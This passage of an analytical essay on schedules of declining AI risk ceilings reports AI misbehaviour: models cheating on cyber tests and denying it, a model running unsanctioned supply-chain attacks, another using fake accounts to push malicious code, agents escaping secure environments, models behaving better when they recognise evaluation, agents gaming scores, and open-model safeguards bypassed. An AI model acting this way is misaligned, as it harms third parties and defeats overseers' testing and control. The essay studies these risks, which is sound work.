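Refusals can change after release too. In *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026), SecureBio reports running the same 542 biology prompts on a range of models at regular intervals. Most results were stable over the first month, but the share of harmless prompts that one Anthropic model answered rose from about 37 to 57 percent. A developer's launch-day figures may therefore not describe the model people use a few months later.

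### Rates of misaligned behaviour

An AI risk ceiling is also meant to prevent loss of control, which, unlike misuse, could come from the models themselves without a malicious person. Measured progress is less encouraging there than on misuse. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that UK AISI tested five frontier models on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked. UK AISI describes its cheating rates as lower bounds because its automatic monitor may miss some cases.

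In one comparison, a newer model behaved less safely than its predecessors. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, UK AISI gave it simulated cybersecurity tests and recorded how often it attacked targets outside its task. *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (UK AISI, 2026) reports that the model attempted unsanctioned attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 did. In 29.2% of the simulations, it ran supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other programs depend on (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*). If the attack rate is a fair proxy for protection against this failure, that protection shrank between the models, although the schedules require it to grow several-fold a year.

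AISI switched off the filters that normally block such actions, so the test measured what the model attempts rather than what it could do in ordinary use. The danger also depends on how well the filters work. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that each new generation of models behaves better than the last.

When newer models behave better, it can be hard to tell why. During an AISI evaluation, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to accept malicious code. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested. Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models did better because of improved training or because they recognised that they were being evaluated.

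Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, considers this a general problem. In a lecture that Gibbs (2026) covers in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, Christiano said that systems already adjust their behaviour to what they think an evaluator is looking for. This could greatly distort a measured trend. Suppose a model misbehaves in 20 percent of real tasks, but recognises three quarters of tests as tests and behaves perfectly in those. Its measured rate of misbehaviour would be 5 percent. If its predecessor misbehaved equally often but never recognised a test, the measured rate would fall from 20 to 5 percent between the two models, even though their behaviour in real tasks was equally bad.

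Developers' own reports do not settle how fast safety is improving. FAR.AI notes that companies have usually described their safeguards in their own terms and compared each model with its predecessor, which can show improvement but not whether a model is secure by a common standard. Companies also control what they publish. In a passage quoted by Ball (2026) in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, Amodei admits of Anthropic's model cards and risk reports that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". A yearly factor calculated from such reports could reflect changes in the tests, or in what the company chose to publish, as much as changes in safety.

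Protection includes the ability to catch misbehaviour. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found in December that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee in many respects, in some cases faster than AISI had expected.

Real incidents avoid some of the problems of artificial tests. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that in 2026, agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic reached the internet from supposedly secure internal environments and hacked into companies. Agents also acted against real people during a UK AISI test. UK AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations, tightened internet access and added real-time monitoring before it resumed most of its testing, according to *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

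Calculating a failure rate from these incidents would require knowing how many agents companies ran and for how long. Incidents could increase because agents behave worse, because companies run more of them, or because agents get better at escaping. All three matter for the total hazard, since a risk ceiling does not rise when companies run more agents. UK AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) concludes that capability progress has outpaced several of the practices that companies use to manage risk.

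### AI agents as safety researchers

Past rates of safety improvement may be a poor guide to future ones if AI takes over much of the safety research. The best evidence for this is *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026). The researchers chose ten failures that public benchmarks already measure, including deception, jailbreaks and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). AI agents based on Claude proposed training methods and data for small open models, tested the results and tried again. The agents had to improve several safety benchmarks at once while largely preserving the models' general ability.

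The agents reduced all ten failures. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the best methods also worked on benchmarks withheld from the agents, in simulated conversations designed to provoke misbehaviour, and on models up to 4.7 times larger than those the agents had worked on. For deception, the agents closed 85 percent of the gap between the original model and a perfect score, while ideas from experienced human researchers closed 20 percent. The comparison somewhat favours the agents, because it compares their best ideas, refined by repeated testing, with the average human idea.

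If the remaining gap is treated as a failure rate, closing 85 percent of it divides the rate by 6.7, and closing 20 percent divides it by 1.25. A factor of 6.7 would be more than schedule A requires in one year when danger quadruples. But it is a single improvement to small models that had not had the best available safety training. To meet the schedule, researchers would have to find a similar gain every year, on systems that already include the previous gains, and the study doesn't show whether that is possible.

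This kind of research can be cheap. Anthropic's *Automated alignment researchers* describes an earlier experiment in which nine agents worked in parallel on a problem in training models without fully reliable labels. After 800 hours of combined work, their method closed 97 percent of the performance gap between a model trained on the unreliable labels and one trained on correct labels. The work cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour. If similar methods work on frontier models, they could raise the productivity of safety research, which is the most important unknown in Gan's model.

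Both experiments gave the agents a score to improve, but there may be no score that measures the most worrying failures. Scores can also be misleading. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes three research projects at Arcadia Impact in which agents produced hundreds of jargon-filled batches of changes, and researchers who read them often came away with wrong impressions. Agents told to raise a score sometimes cheated openly, and it was hard to predict when. They also often misunderstood the purpose of a task and improved a number that had little to do with it.

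*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) criticises a plan in which AI agents build increasingly sophisticated evidence that each new generation is safe, and people gradually hand over more of the research. It argues that this plan could be dangerous even if the agents do not try to sabotage the work, because errors in the evidence could convince researchers that a badly misaligned system is safe. Measured protection would then grow quickly while actual protection grew slowly or not at all. Fast progress on benchmarks is therefore stronger evidence for a regulator when people who did not design the training methods can confirm it with new tests.

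### What Christiano and Amodei expect

Some experts go beyond the measurements and estimate the hazard directly. Christiano put the risk of an AI takeover over the next year closer to 10 percent than to 1 percent in an interview (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*), and significantly above 10 percent if developers proceed as fast as possible, without precautions that would slow them down. Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that Christiano considers a takeover "something like a coin flip" over three years at the fastest possible pace.

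Christiano's main reason is speed. He sees about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year on the current path, and thinks people would quite likely lose the ability to control their systems during such rapid progress. Companies would find it hard to slow down then, because their security is too weak to stop others from stealing the models or the methods behind them. Christiano also doubts that today's risk assessment would reveal problems in time. According to Patel's summary, he expects better training and grading to help for the next few generations of models, but gives no single current approach better than even odds of controlling superintelligence.

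Amodei's judgment is more optimistic, though he also calls for slowing down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he argues that the risk depends on how developers train, inspect and safeguard their models, and on whether they hold them back when something looks wrong. AI can also help defend against carelessly built or misused AI. He writes that with the right choices "we can make [the risks] very small", but he gives no number.

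*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) argues that the present pace is too fast, partly because AI increasingly speeds up its own development. Amodei also fears that within 6 to 12 months, a group of agents as misaligned as those in OpenAI's incident, but more capable, could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers. He thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, because safety research is much more productive on today's models.

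Lifland (2026), writing for the AI Futures Project in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, which would probably require an international agreement.

None of these judgments comes from a measured failure rate, and the people making them either have ties to the companies concerned or work on proposals to slow those companies down. The judgments do show how far above the schedules' ceilings the risk may start. A 10 percent risk over a year is a hazard of 0.105, about 105 times schedule A's first ceiling. In Gan's model, at the fitted productivity, reducing a hazard by that factor takes about 20 months if all compute goes to safety research and about four and a half years at the usual 5 percent, assuming capability does not advance in the meantime. Amodei's year or two and Lifland's many years could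 therefore both be right, depending on how much of the industry's compute goes to safety. The calculation is rough because much of the risk Christiano describes would come from models that companies have not built yet.

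## Whether catastrophic risk can keep falling indefinitely

The total can be finite only if the annual hazard tends towards zero, and setting a rule does not make that achievable. If nobody can push the hazard below some minimum above zero, schedules A, B and C will all eventually set ceilings that developers cannot meet. The hopeful view, which philosophers call the time of perils hypothesis, is that humanity is living through an unusually dangerous period, after which the risk will fall to a very low level and stay there. Its defenders mostly argue that growing wealth or better technology will reduce the risk.

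### Buying safety with growing wealth

In their December 2024 draft, Trammell and Aschenbrenner ask how much consumption a planner would give up for safety as an economy grows. The level of technology, A, is also the most that people could consume. The planner chooses what share x of this they do consume, so consumption C is A·x. The rest is the price of safety, such as the cost of banning a risky process or of watching for new pandemics. The hazard is

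hazard = constant × A^α × x^β

If x stays the same, the hazard rises as technology advances. The draft assumes that β is larger than α, so the hazard would fall if a society held its consumption constant and put all further growth into safety. It also assumes that β is above 1, which gives safety spending diminishing returns.

A richer planner sacrifices more because extra consumption matters less to rich people. The parameter γ measures how fast its value declines: doubling consumption divides the value of one more dollar by 2^γ. Giving up 1 percent of consumption therefore costs an amount proportional to C^(1 − γ), which shrinks with wealth if γ is above 1. In return, the hazard falls by about β percent. The planner multiplies that reduction by v, the value placed on humanity's future. At the best choice the cost and the benefit are equal, so

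hazard = C^(1 − γ)/(βv)

While people are poor, sacrifices to reduce risk are not worthwhile, so the hazard rises as technology advances. Once such sacrifices become worthwhile, the long-run outcome depends on γ.

| γ | Value of the future, v | Hazard in the long run | Chance of lasting survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 1 | Levels off | Falls exponentially | Positive |
| Exactly 1 | Grows linearly | Falls as 1/t | Zero |
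| Below 1 | Grows exponentially | Levels off above zero | Zero |

This rise and fall in the hazard is called an existential risk Kuznets curve, after a similar pattern that economists have proposed for pollution. Most estimates of γ from studies of investment and labour supply are above 1. But those estimates come from people at present-day incomes, and the argument works only if γ stays above 1 at incomes many times higher.

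Trammell and Aschenbrenner simulate the case with γ = 1.5, α = 1, β = 2 and growth of 2 percent a year. The hazard is about 0.1 percent a year today, rises for roughly another 25 years and then declines. The probability of surviving from today onwards is about 65 percent, which corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 0.43, or 43 times the total allowance of schedules A, B and C. They chose some of the parameters to make the graph clear, so the 65 percent is an illustration rather than a forecast.

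The decline is slow as well. Its long-run rate is

growth rate × (β − α)(γ − 1)/(β + γ − 1)

which is 0.4 percent a year in the simulation, against schedule A's 10 percent. Even an enormous γ could not raise it above 2 percent. To match schedule A with the other parameters unchanged, potential consumption would have to grow by about 70 percent a year. The sacrifices are also very large. At the long-run rates, after three centuries of decline people would consume only about 3 percent of what they could. They would still consume eleven times as much as at the start, but the hazard would only have fallen to 30 percent of its peak.

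If growth slows, even this decline may be too slow to keep the total hazard finite. If technology grows as a power of time, t^k, instead of exponentially, the hazard also falls as a power law. With the simulation's parameters, its total is then finite only if k is above 5.

The assumption that β exceeds α is harder to defend for AI than for technology in general. If unprotected hazard quadruples every year, as in the earlier illustrations, while potential consumption grows by 10 percent, α is about 14.5. For β to exceed α, each 1 percent of consumption given up would then have to cut the hazard by about 14 percent. The first few sacrifices might do this, because societies spend so little on AI safety now, but later ones would have to work just as well. The best reply is probably that the hazard cannot keep growing this fast, and that long-run survival depends only on the eventual values of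 α and β.

### What changed between 2019 and 2025

Aschenbrenner's original 2019 paper found that catastrophe is unavoidable for some parameters. In its model, the hazard is proportional to C^ε/H^β, where C is total consumption and H is the total output of safety goods. If ε is larger than β, doubling both C and H raises the hazard, so a bigger economy is more dangerous. If safety also always gets the same share of workers and scientists, the hazard grows without limit.

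Moving people into safety work can reverse this, but only up to a point. Long-run growth in the 2019 model comes from population, because more people have more ideas. Let R be the growth in output per person that each 1 percent of population growth eventually produces. Catastrophe is certain if

(ε − β)/β > R

For example, take ε = 0.75, β = 0.4, R = 0.5 and a population that grows by 1 percent a year. If consumption per person stays constant, the growing scale of the economy raises the hazard by 0.35 percent a year. Even if nearly everyone works on safety, their progress lowers it by only 0.2 percent a year. Aschenbrenner cites estimates of R between 0.5 and 2 and calls this case "surprisingly possible".

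The 2024 draft has no such result, mainly because it leaves out population growth and assumes that β is above α. Trammell and Aschenbrenner explain that if β were not above α, only a fall in consumption towards zero could prevent catastrophe. The speed of growth would then make no difference to the outcome. That is a fair reason to leave the case out of a study of growth, but it is not evidence that the real-world parameters are favourable.

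The December 2025 version separates two routes to safety, technological solutions and the wealth effect, and also reaches a different main conclusion. According to the 2024 abstract, speeding up technology in every sector lowers long-run risk except under extreme policy failures or when speed itself adds to the risk. The 2025 abstract focuses on the growth rate that minimizes total risk. This rate "may easily be high", and below it, faster growth improves both consumption and safety. Step risk can keep the rate finite, according to a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026).

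*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) draws a more cautious lesson from the same family of models. It describes how societies in Aschenbrenner's model and an earlier one by Charles Jones "pivot to safety" as they get richer and accept slower growth. The paper takes this as a reason to consider giving safety more weight than faster growth, other things being equal.

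### Technology that removes the danger

New technology could lower the hazard even if nobody became more willing to pay for safety. Vaccines made plagues less dangerous, for example. Similarly, AI systems that reliably do what people intend might take over the work of aligning their successors, find dangerous systems early and repair the software that attackers exploit. The forum post *longtermists should worry about ai not being developed* goes further and argues that without advanced AI, humanity would stagnate forever and could probably never protect itself against all natural risks or settle other stars.

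Today's measurements cannot refute this argument, because safety tools may be weak compared with the dangers now and strong later. Aschenbrenner's condition for certain catastrophe could therefore hold today and fail in fifty years. But this also makes the argument hard to support. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that if technology alone affects the hazard and has raised it so far, speeding up progress relies on "blind hope" that the trend reverses.

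A single breakthrough, however large, would not be enough, because the hazard would then stay constant at its new level. Running out of dangerous inventions would not be enough either, because it would end step risk but leave the state risk from everything already invented.

Risk would have to keep falling, and there are at least two ways it could. First, each generation of AI might make the next one more reliable. If the first handover between generations carries a 1 percent risk and each later one carries half the risk of the one before, the risks add up to 2 percent. Second, humanity could spread to distant settlements, which would work like Sandberg and Armstrong's independent copies. This protects well against an asteroid or a local war, but less well against a hostile AI, which could travel wherever people can.

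### What survival itself would show

If people are still alive in a thousand years, they will have reason to think the hazard was lower than their ancestors feared, because dangerous worlds are less likely to last that long. The estimated hazard therefore falls over time even if nothing gets safer.

Suppose the true hazard is constant but unknown, and assessors start with an exponential distribution over its possible values, with a mean of 0.1 percent a year. By Bayes' rule, after t years without a catastrophe the mean falls to 1/(1,000 + t) a year.

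| Years survived | Average estimate of the hazard | Chance of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 percent | 100 percent |
| 1,000 | 0.05 percent | 50 percent |
| 9,000 | 0.01 percent | 10 percent |
| 99,000 | 0.001 percent | 1 percent |

An annual hazard known to be 0.1 percent would leave only about a 1 in 8,000 chance of surviving 9,000 years, so uncertainty about the hazard improves the odds. But the estimate declines only hyperbolically, so the chance of surviving forever is still zero, as it is under any set of beliefs that gives no weight to worlds where the total hazard is finite. An assessor who learns only from survival therefore cannot permanently keep the estimate under a declining ceiling with a finite total. This learning is also far too slow to help in the near future, since five years without a catastrophe lower the estimate from 0.1 to 0.0995 percent.

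The calculation shows that assigning a positive chance to lasting survival requires believing that the hazard may tend to zero, but not that it probably does. For example, someone who gives a 10 percent probability to Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulated path, and expects eventual catastrophe otherwise, should put the chance of lasting survival at 6.5 percent.

### Thorstad's objections

The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that anyone has given good reasons to expect such a decline. In *High risk, low reward*, he argues that, across a range of assumptions, reducing existential risk is less valuable when the risk is high. This is easiest to see if the risk is the same in every century. At 20 percent per century, humanity can expect to survive four more centuries, and removing this century's risk entirely raises that to five. At 1 percent, removing this century's risk raises the expected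 survival time from 99 centuries to 100. The gain is one century in both cases because the later risks remain. Safety work today secures a very long future only if later centuries are far safer than this one.

*Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad, 2023) makes a related criticism of calculations that look at cumulative risk instead of the risk in each period and that ignore background risk. A small reduction in cumulative risk can require an extraordinary level of safety in every period. For humanity to have even a one in a million chance of surviving a billion years, the average risk has to be below about 1.4 in a million per century. Toby Ord's estimate for the coming century is 1 in 6, more than 100,000 times higher.

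Schedule A would bring the permitted risk below that level in about 85 years. Writing those ceilings into law is easy, but that doesn't show the actual hazard would follow them, and Thorstad asks why it would.

Thorstad regards the wealth argument as the best case for the time of perils hypothesis, according to *Summary*, an online digest of *High risk, low reward*. But he objects that Aschenbrenner's original model ties the hazard to consumption, while the most worrying risks plausibly come from advancing technology. The 2024 draft makes the hazard rise directly with technology, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe this addresses his criticism. It does address where the danger comes from, but the planner in the new model can still reduce the danger from any technology by giving up some consumption, which may not work for methods that many people already know.

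Catastrophic risk must have been low for most of humanity's existence, so if it is high now, it has risen recently. That record is consistent with risk later falling or staying high permanently, so it is a poor basis for either assuming the time of perils hypothesis or dismissing it as wildly improbable.

### Who acts as the planner

The wealth argument is about what a single planner would do, but no such planner exists. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that with bad enough policy, faster growth can raise long-run risk. In the Australian Treasury lecture *The economics of human extinction* (2026), the politician and economist Andrew Leigh explains why real societies spend too little on survival. Future people cannot vote or pay for protection. Each country hopes others will bear the cost. Companies profit from capability, while much of the benefit of their safety work goes to rivals and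 later generations.

The world seems to spend far less on reducing existential risk than would be justified. Leigh cites work by Jones in which even people who care nothing about future generations should spend more than 8 percent of GDP a year on reducing AI's existential risk in the main selfish case, and at least 1 percent in some others. Ord estimated that in 2020 the world spent about $100 million on work aimed specifically at existential risks of all kinds, or about one ten-thousandth of 1 percent of world output. Trammell and Aschenbrenner consider this a great underestimate, because it leaves out the cost of regulation and work done mainly for other reasons. Even a thousandfold correction would raise the figure only to around 0.1 percent.

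If rivalry causes this gap, more wealth does not close it. In *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a forum discussion of the 2019 paper, Carl Shulman argues that fear of falling behind or being conquered can drive spending on war and dangerous technology at any level of consumption. A rich country that fears defeat may reasonably see an unsafe weapon as protection.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies the same problem among AI companies. Each company divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of building artificial general intelligence (AGI) first, and safety, which lowers the risk of catastrophe but delays AGI. When the industry's resources are split among more companies, a larger share goes to speed, and the winning system is more likely to cause a catastrophe. Beyond a critical market size, companies race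 even though the expected value of reaching AGI is negative for them.

In this model, giving each company more resources always makes the technology arrive sooner, but whether it raises or lowers the risk of doom depends on whether the market is above or below the critical size. Greater wealth therefore doesn't automatically tend to increase safety among competitors, whereas it does under a single planner. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that policy can improve welfare in some circumstances, through mergers, limits on resources, binding commitments or a cautious public developer.

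A binding risk ceiling can do the job of the planner in the wealth model, because it makes every competitor spend on safety at once. Growth would then reduce the hazard indirectly, by making people willing to accept a strict ceiling. If governments never agree on a ceiling, higher incomes may do little to reduce the hazard.

### Whether stopping is safe

If safety comes only with further progress, stopping at a risky level eventually leads to catastrophe. In *The Risks of Stagnation*, Aschenbrenner concludes that "it is stagnation that is risky and it is growth that leads to safety".

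In the 2024 simulation, permanent stagnation today would hold the hazard at about 0.1 percent a year, while continued growth would raise it by more than half before eventually lowering it. A rough calculation from the simulation's parameters shows that stagnation would be safer for nearly three centuries, until its cumulative hazard overtook that of continued growth. Someone who cares mainly about people alive today and their grandchildren would therefore choose stagnation, while someone who cares about the next ten thousand years would choose growth.

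Step risk strengthens the case for stopping. Trammell and Aschenbrenner state that a complete stop is the safest path if all the danger comes from making new advances. Slowing down alone does not avoid that danger, because the world still makes every advance. They find that a planner's response can even make faster progress safer under step risk, since one safety effort may cover several experiments at once. For example, wastewater monitoring can detect a leak from any number of laboratories, whereas each laboratory needs its own protective equipment. AI safety includes both kinds of work, since developers can reuse a good monitoring method but must test each new model separately.

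Most real choices involve both state risk and step risk. Suppose existing AI carries a state risk of 0.01 percent a year that nobody can reduce without a more advanced system. Developing that system carries a step risk of 5 percent, and the risk in all the years afterward adds up to 1 percent. Stopping forever carries less total risk for about the first 610 years and more after that. A 20-year pause is a much easier decision. It adds 0.2 percentage points of state risk, so it lowers total risk if research during the pause cuts the step risk from 5 percent to less than about 4.8 percent.

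Advocates of a ban on frontier AI make a similar distinction. *Can a monitoring regime last forever?*, from If Anyone Builds It, rejects the choice between racing ahead with AI and letting civilisation fade out on one planet, and argues that humanity should find another route to an equally good future. On this view, other technology can keep advancing, so halting one dangerous line of research is not stagnation. The disagreement with the forum post on AI and stagnation is about whether lasting safety is achievable without advanced AI, and nobody knows whether it is.

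Growth models do not establish that transformative AI should be built. The economists Growiec and Prettner model futures that range from explosive growth to extinction, and Leigh reports that in some versions of their model a representative person would prefer never to develop the technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that their own results are no argument against regulating risky technologies, since strict regulation is a large part of how growth lowers risk in their model.

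A declining ceiling fits either view better than a permanent freeze does, because it still allows advances that are safe enough. But if the state risk of existing systems can fall only through an advance whose step risk is above the ceiling, developers' only legal option is to withdraw the systems they have. That removes the danger only if everyone else's copies disappear too.

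## Risk that remains as older AI capabilities spread

A ceiling on frontier developers limits the hazard from their own systems, but not the hazard from other people's use of capabilities that were at the frontier a year or two earlier. Those older capabilities are cheaper, other companies have copied them, and anyone may be able to download a model that has them. If this wider use carries a hazard that the developers cannot reduce, the declining ceiling will eventually fall below the level of that hazard.

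Open-weight models are the clearest case. Anyone can download, run and modify their weights, the numbers that determine a model's behaviour. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* points out that once the weights are public, the developer permanently loses the ability to monitor use, control access or withdraw the model. A company that discovers a dangerous flaw in its open model cannot recall the copies on thousands of private computers, whereas it could switch off a closed model.

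### What the floor is made of

The hazard from a widely available capability is roughly a product of four numbers:

hazard = N × a × s × m

Here N is the number of actors with access, and a is the chance per year that one of them makes an attempt that could end in catastrophe. s is the chance that an attempt would succeed without defences, and m is the share of those otherwise successful attempts that defences miss. If defences stop 99 percent of them, m is 1 percent. An attempt can be deliberate or reckless, such as releasing an agent that then escapes control.

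Nobody has measured a, s or m for a catastrophe of this size, so the numbers in the table are invented. In each row, a is 1 in 1 million and s is 1 in 1,000.

| Situation | Actors with access | Share defences miss | Hazard per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few actors have access | 100,000 | 1% | 1 in 1 million |
| Access spreads | 10 million | 1% | 1 in 10,000 |
| Defences improve tenfold | 10 million | 0.1% | 1 in 100,000 |

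The hazard rises as long as access spreads faster than defences improve. If the number of actors grows by 50 percent a year, the share that defences miss has to fall by a third every year to keep the hazard constant. A share that starts at 1 percent would have to fall to 0.017 percent within ten years.

The number of people is limited, so the number of actors, N, should eventually stop growing, unless AI agents that act on their own also count. The hazard then levels off, and it falls only if attempts become rarer, less likely to succeed or easier to stop. A hazard that starts at 1 in 100,000 a year and halves every ten years adds up to only 0.015 percent over all time. The total is infinite if the hazard instead falls in proportion to 1 divided by the year number.

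New capabilities can keep the hazard up even if defences eventually deal with each old one. Suppose a new dangerous capability becomes widely available every five years and adds 1 in 100,000 to the yearly hazard. If defences never improve, the hazard reaches 20 in 100,000 within a century, and the risk over that century is about 1 percent. If defences instead halve the hazard from each capability every ten years, the combined hazard settles between 2.4 and 3.4 in 100,000. The hazard summed over all years is therefore infinite, even though each capability contributes a finite amount. The yearly hazard falls below that level only if new capabilities arrive less often or each starts out less dangerous than the last.

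### How long open models take to catch up

The delay before open-weight models match the frontier is the easiest of these drivers to measure. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares each open release with the first public proprietary model to reach the same score on a common index. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 64 days behind when its weights were released on 4 November 2026. It was still the best open model on 3 December, by which time the gap had grown to 93 days. Amazon Ergo, the best open model from the United States, was 175 days behind at its release.

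Epoch AI found that open models trailed the leading companies' models by an average of four months between January and May 2026, or six months under a stricter definition of catching up. It thinks these figures may understate the gap, because open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks and leading companies do not always release their best models. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) estimated that the open model DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind.

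Skill at cyberattacks affects the hazard more directly than general ability does. In mid-2026, AISI found open models four to seven months behind on cyber tasks, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. In *The Epoch Brief* in October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported a gap of six to seven months for GLM-5.3, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai. These estimates use different tests, so they do not establish a trend, but all the current ones are under a year.

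A delay of several months reduces the danger only modestly. If unprotected hazard quadruples every year, as in the earlier illustrations, a model four months behind the frontier has 63 percent of the frontier model's unprotected hazard, and one eight months behind has 40 percent.

Differences in protection can be much larger. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time and never worked against safeguarded Claude models. The researchers work at Anthropic, a competitor of GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai. Suppose a frontier company's safety work divides the hazard by 100, while users of an open model six months behind remove all its protection. For the same amount of use, the open model is then 50 times as dangerous as the frontier model.

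### The falling cost of a fixed capability

As prices fall, more people can use a capability, and each of them can make more attempts. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell 5- to 10-fold a year between April 2024 and November 2025. Better algorithms lowered the price about 3-fold a year, and cheaper hardware and competition accounted for the rest. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that prices fell 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the level of performance. That estimate used prices per token (a piece of text), whereas *The Price of Progress* also counted how many tokens each model needs, and recent models need more.

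Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, measured list prices across the whole market instead of following the cheapest model at each level. At constant quality, the price per token fell by about 40 percent a year from January 2025 to July 2026 (95 percent interval roughly 10 to 59 percent). It did not fall between January and July 2026, and the data do not establish any decline in the price per completed task.

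The different rates lead to very different costs within a few years. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an experiment in which GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, at roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes. If the number of tokens stays the same, such an attack would cost about $220 after three years at Zhu's rate, $8 if prices fell 5-fold a year, and $1 if they fell 10-fold. Many criminals can already afford $1,000, so for attacks like this one, lower prices would mainly increase the number of attempts.

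The newest capabilities start out expensive. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running frontier models was rising 3- to 18-fold a year, because the models were larger and did more reasoning. This limits early access, but according to Epoch AI, models that fit on consumer graphics cards match frontier performance within a year.

### Copying through distillation

A capability can spread even if its developer releases no model weights. In distillation, developers train a "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher". They pay for each difficult answer once and can then reuse it. A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents found that distillation has moved from academic experiments into mainstream industrial use (AsiaOne, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, 2026). In one 2024 project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University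 selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, turned them into 10,750 training examples in two languages, and used them to further train an Alibaba model.

Distillation cannot reproduce all of a leading model's abilities, and developers who use it still need advanced chips. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that reliance on distillation may explain why an earlier Kimi model could not carry out the hardest cyberattacks in a joint British and American test. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese developers are catching up, but two people familiar with the developers called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

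A frontier company can keep its weights secret, obey its ceiling and still add to the risk elsewhere by selling access to its model, because other companies can train their own models on its outputs. Those models gain some of the original's skills but aren't covered by the frontier company's monitoring and account bans. A frontier ceiling still slows the companies that copy, because it limits the capabilities they can copy.

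### Where a falling ceiling meets the floor

A permanent floor of any size makes the total infinite, as a constant ceiling does, but the total may grow very slowly. A floor of 1 in 100,000 a year adds about 1 percent over 1,000 years, which is as much as schedules A, B and C each allow for all time.

Schedule A falls below this floor in year 45, when 0.9^(n − 1) first drops below 0.01. Schedule B, which is 0.608 percent divided by n², falls below it in year 25, when n² first exceeds 608. Schedule C falls below it at the start of year 36, after its seventh halving.

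| Floor per year | A falls below it | B falls below it | C falls below it | Risk from the floor over 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | Year 23 | Year 8 | Year 21 | 9.5% |
| 1 in 100,000 | Year 45 | Year 25 | Year 36 | 1.0% |
| 1 in 1 million | Year 67 | Year 78 | Year 51 | 0.1% |

If the ceiling covers AI hazard from every source, nobody can comply after that date. Even if developers shut down everything they run, the total would still be over the limit. From the start of year 45, schedule A allows less than 0.01 percent risk for the entire future, and a floor of 1 in 100,000 a year uses that up within ten years. If the ceiling covers only hazard from the developers, they can keep complying, but the total hazard stops falling.

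For anyone planning a few centuries ahead, the size of the annual risk floor matters more than whether it lasts forever. A floor of 1 in 10,000 that disappears after 500 years adds ten times as much cumulative hazard as a floor of 1 in 1 million that lasts 5,000 years.

### Whether a floor can last

Defenders can make an old capability less dangerous even after everyone has it. Once they have found and fixed a software flaw, an attacker with the same tools can no longer use it on updated systems. In April 2026, Anthropic gave selected organisations its Claude Mythos Preview model before others had anything similar. Fasano and colleagues report that these organisations found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that GLM-5.3 brought strong abilities of the same kind to the public about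 five months later, although by Z.ai's own figures it was still weaker than Claude Mythos 5 at building attacks (54.4 against 78.0 percent on one benchmark). If defenders can find and fix the flaws before such a capability spreads, it will be much less dangerous when it does.

Five months is a short time to update the world's software, and the Firefox experiment shows that attackers can also use a published fix to find the flaw. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) describes a wave of critical vulnerability disclosures in October 2026 that strained emergency responders. Lambert expects the exponential rise in vulnerabilities to level off, but only after a long time. That would be consistent with a large but finite number of flaws, in which case today's tools would gradually become less useful to attackers.

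Open models also help defenders. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the model-sharing platform Hugging Face used an open model to help defend itself during a breach involving OpenAI. Hugging Face's chief, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic in the same article, calls this overstated because attackers adapt faster. A ransomware group can change its tactics in a week, which is faster than a hospital can change its defenses.

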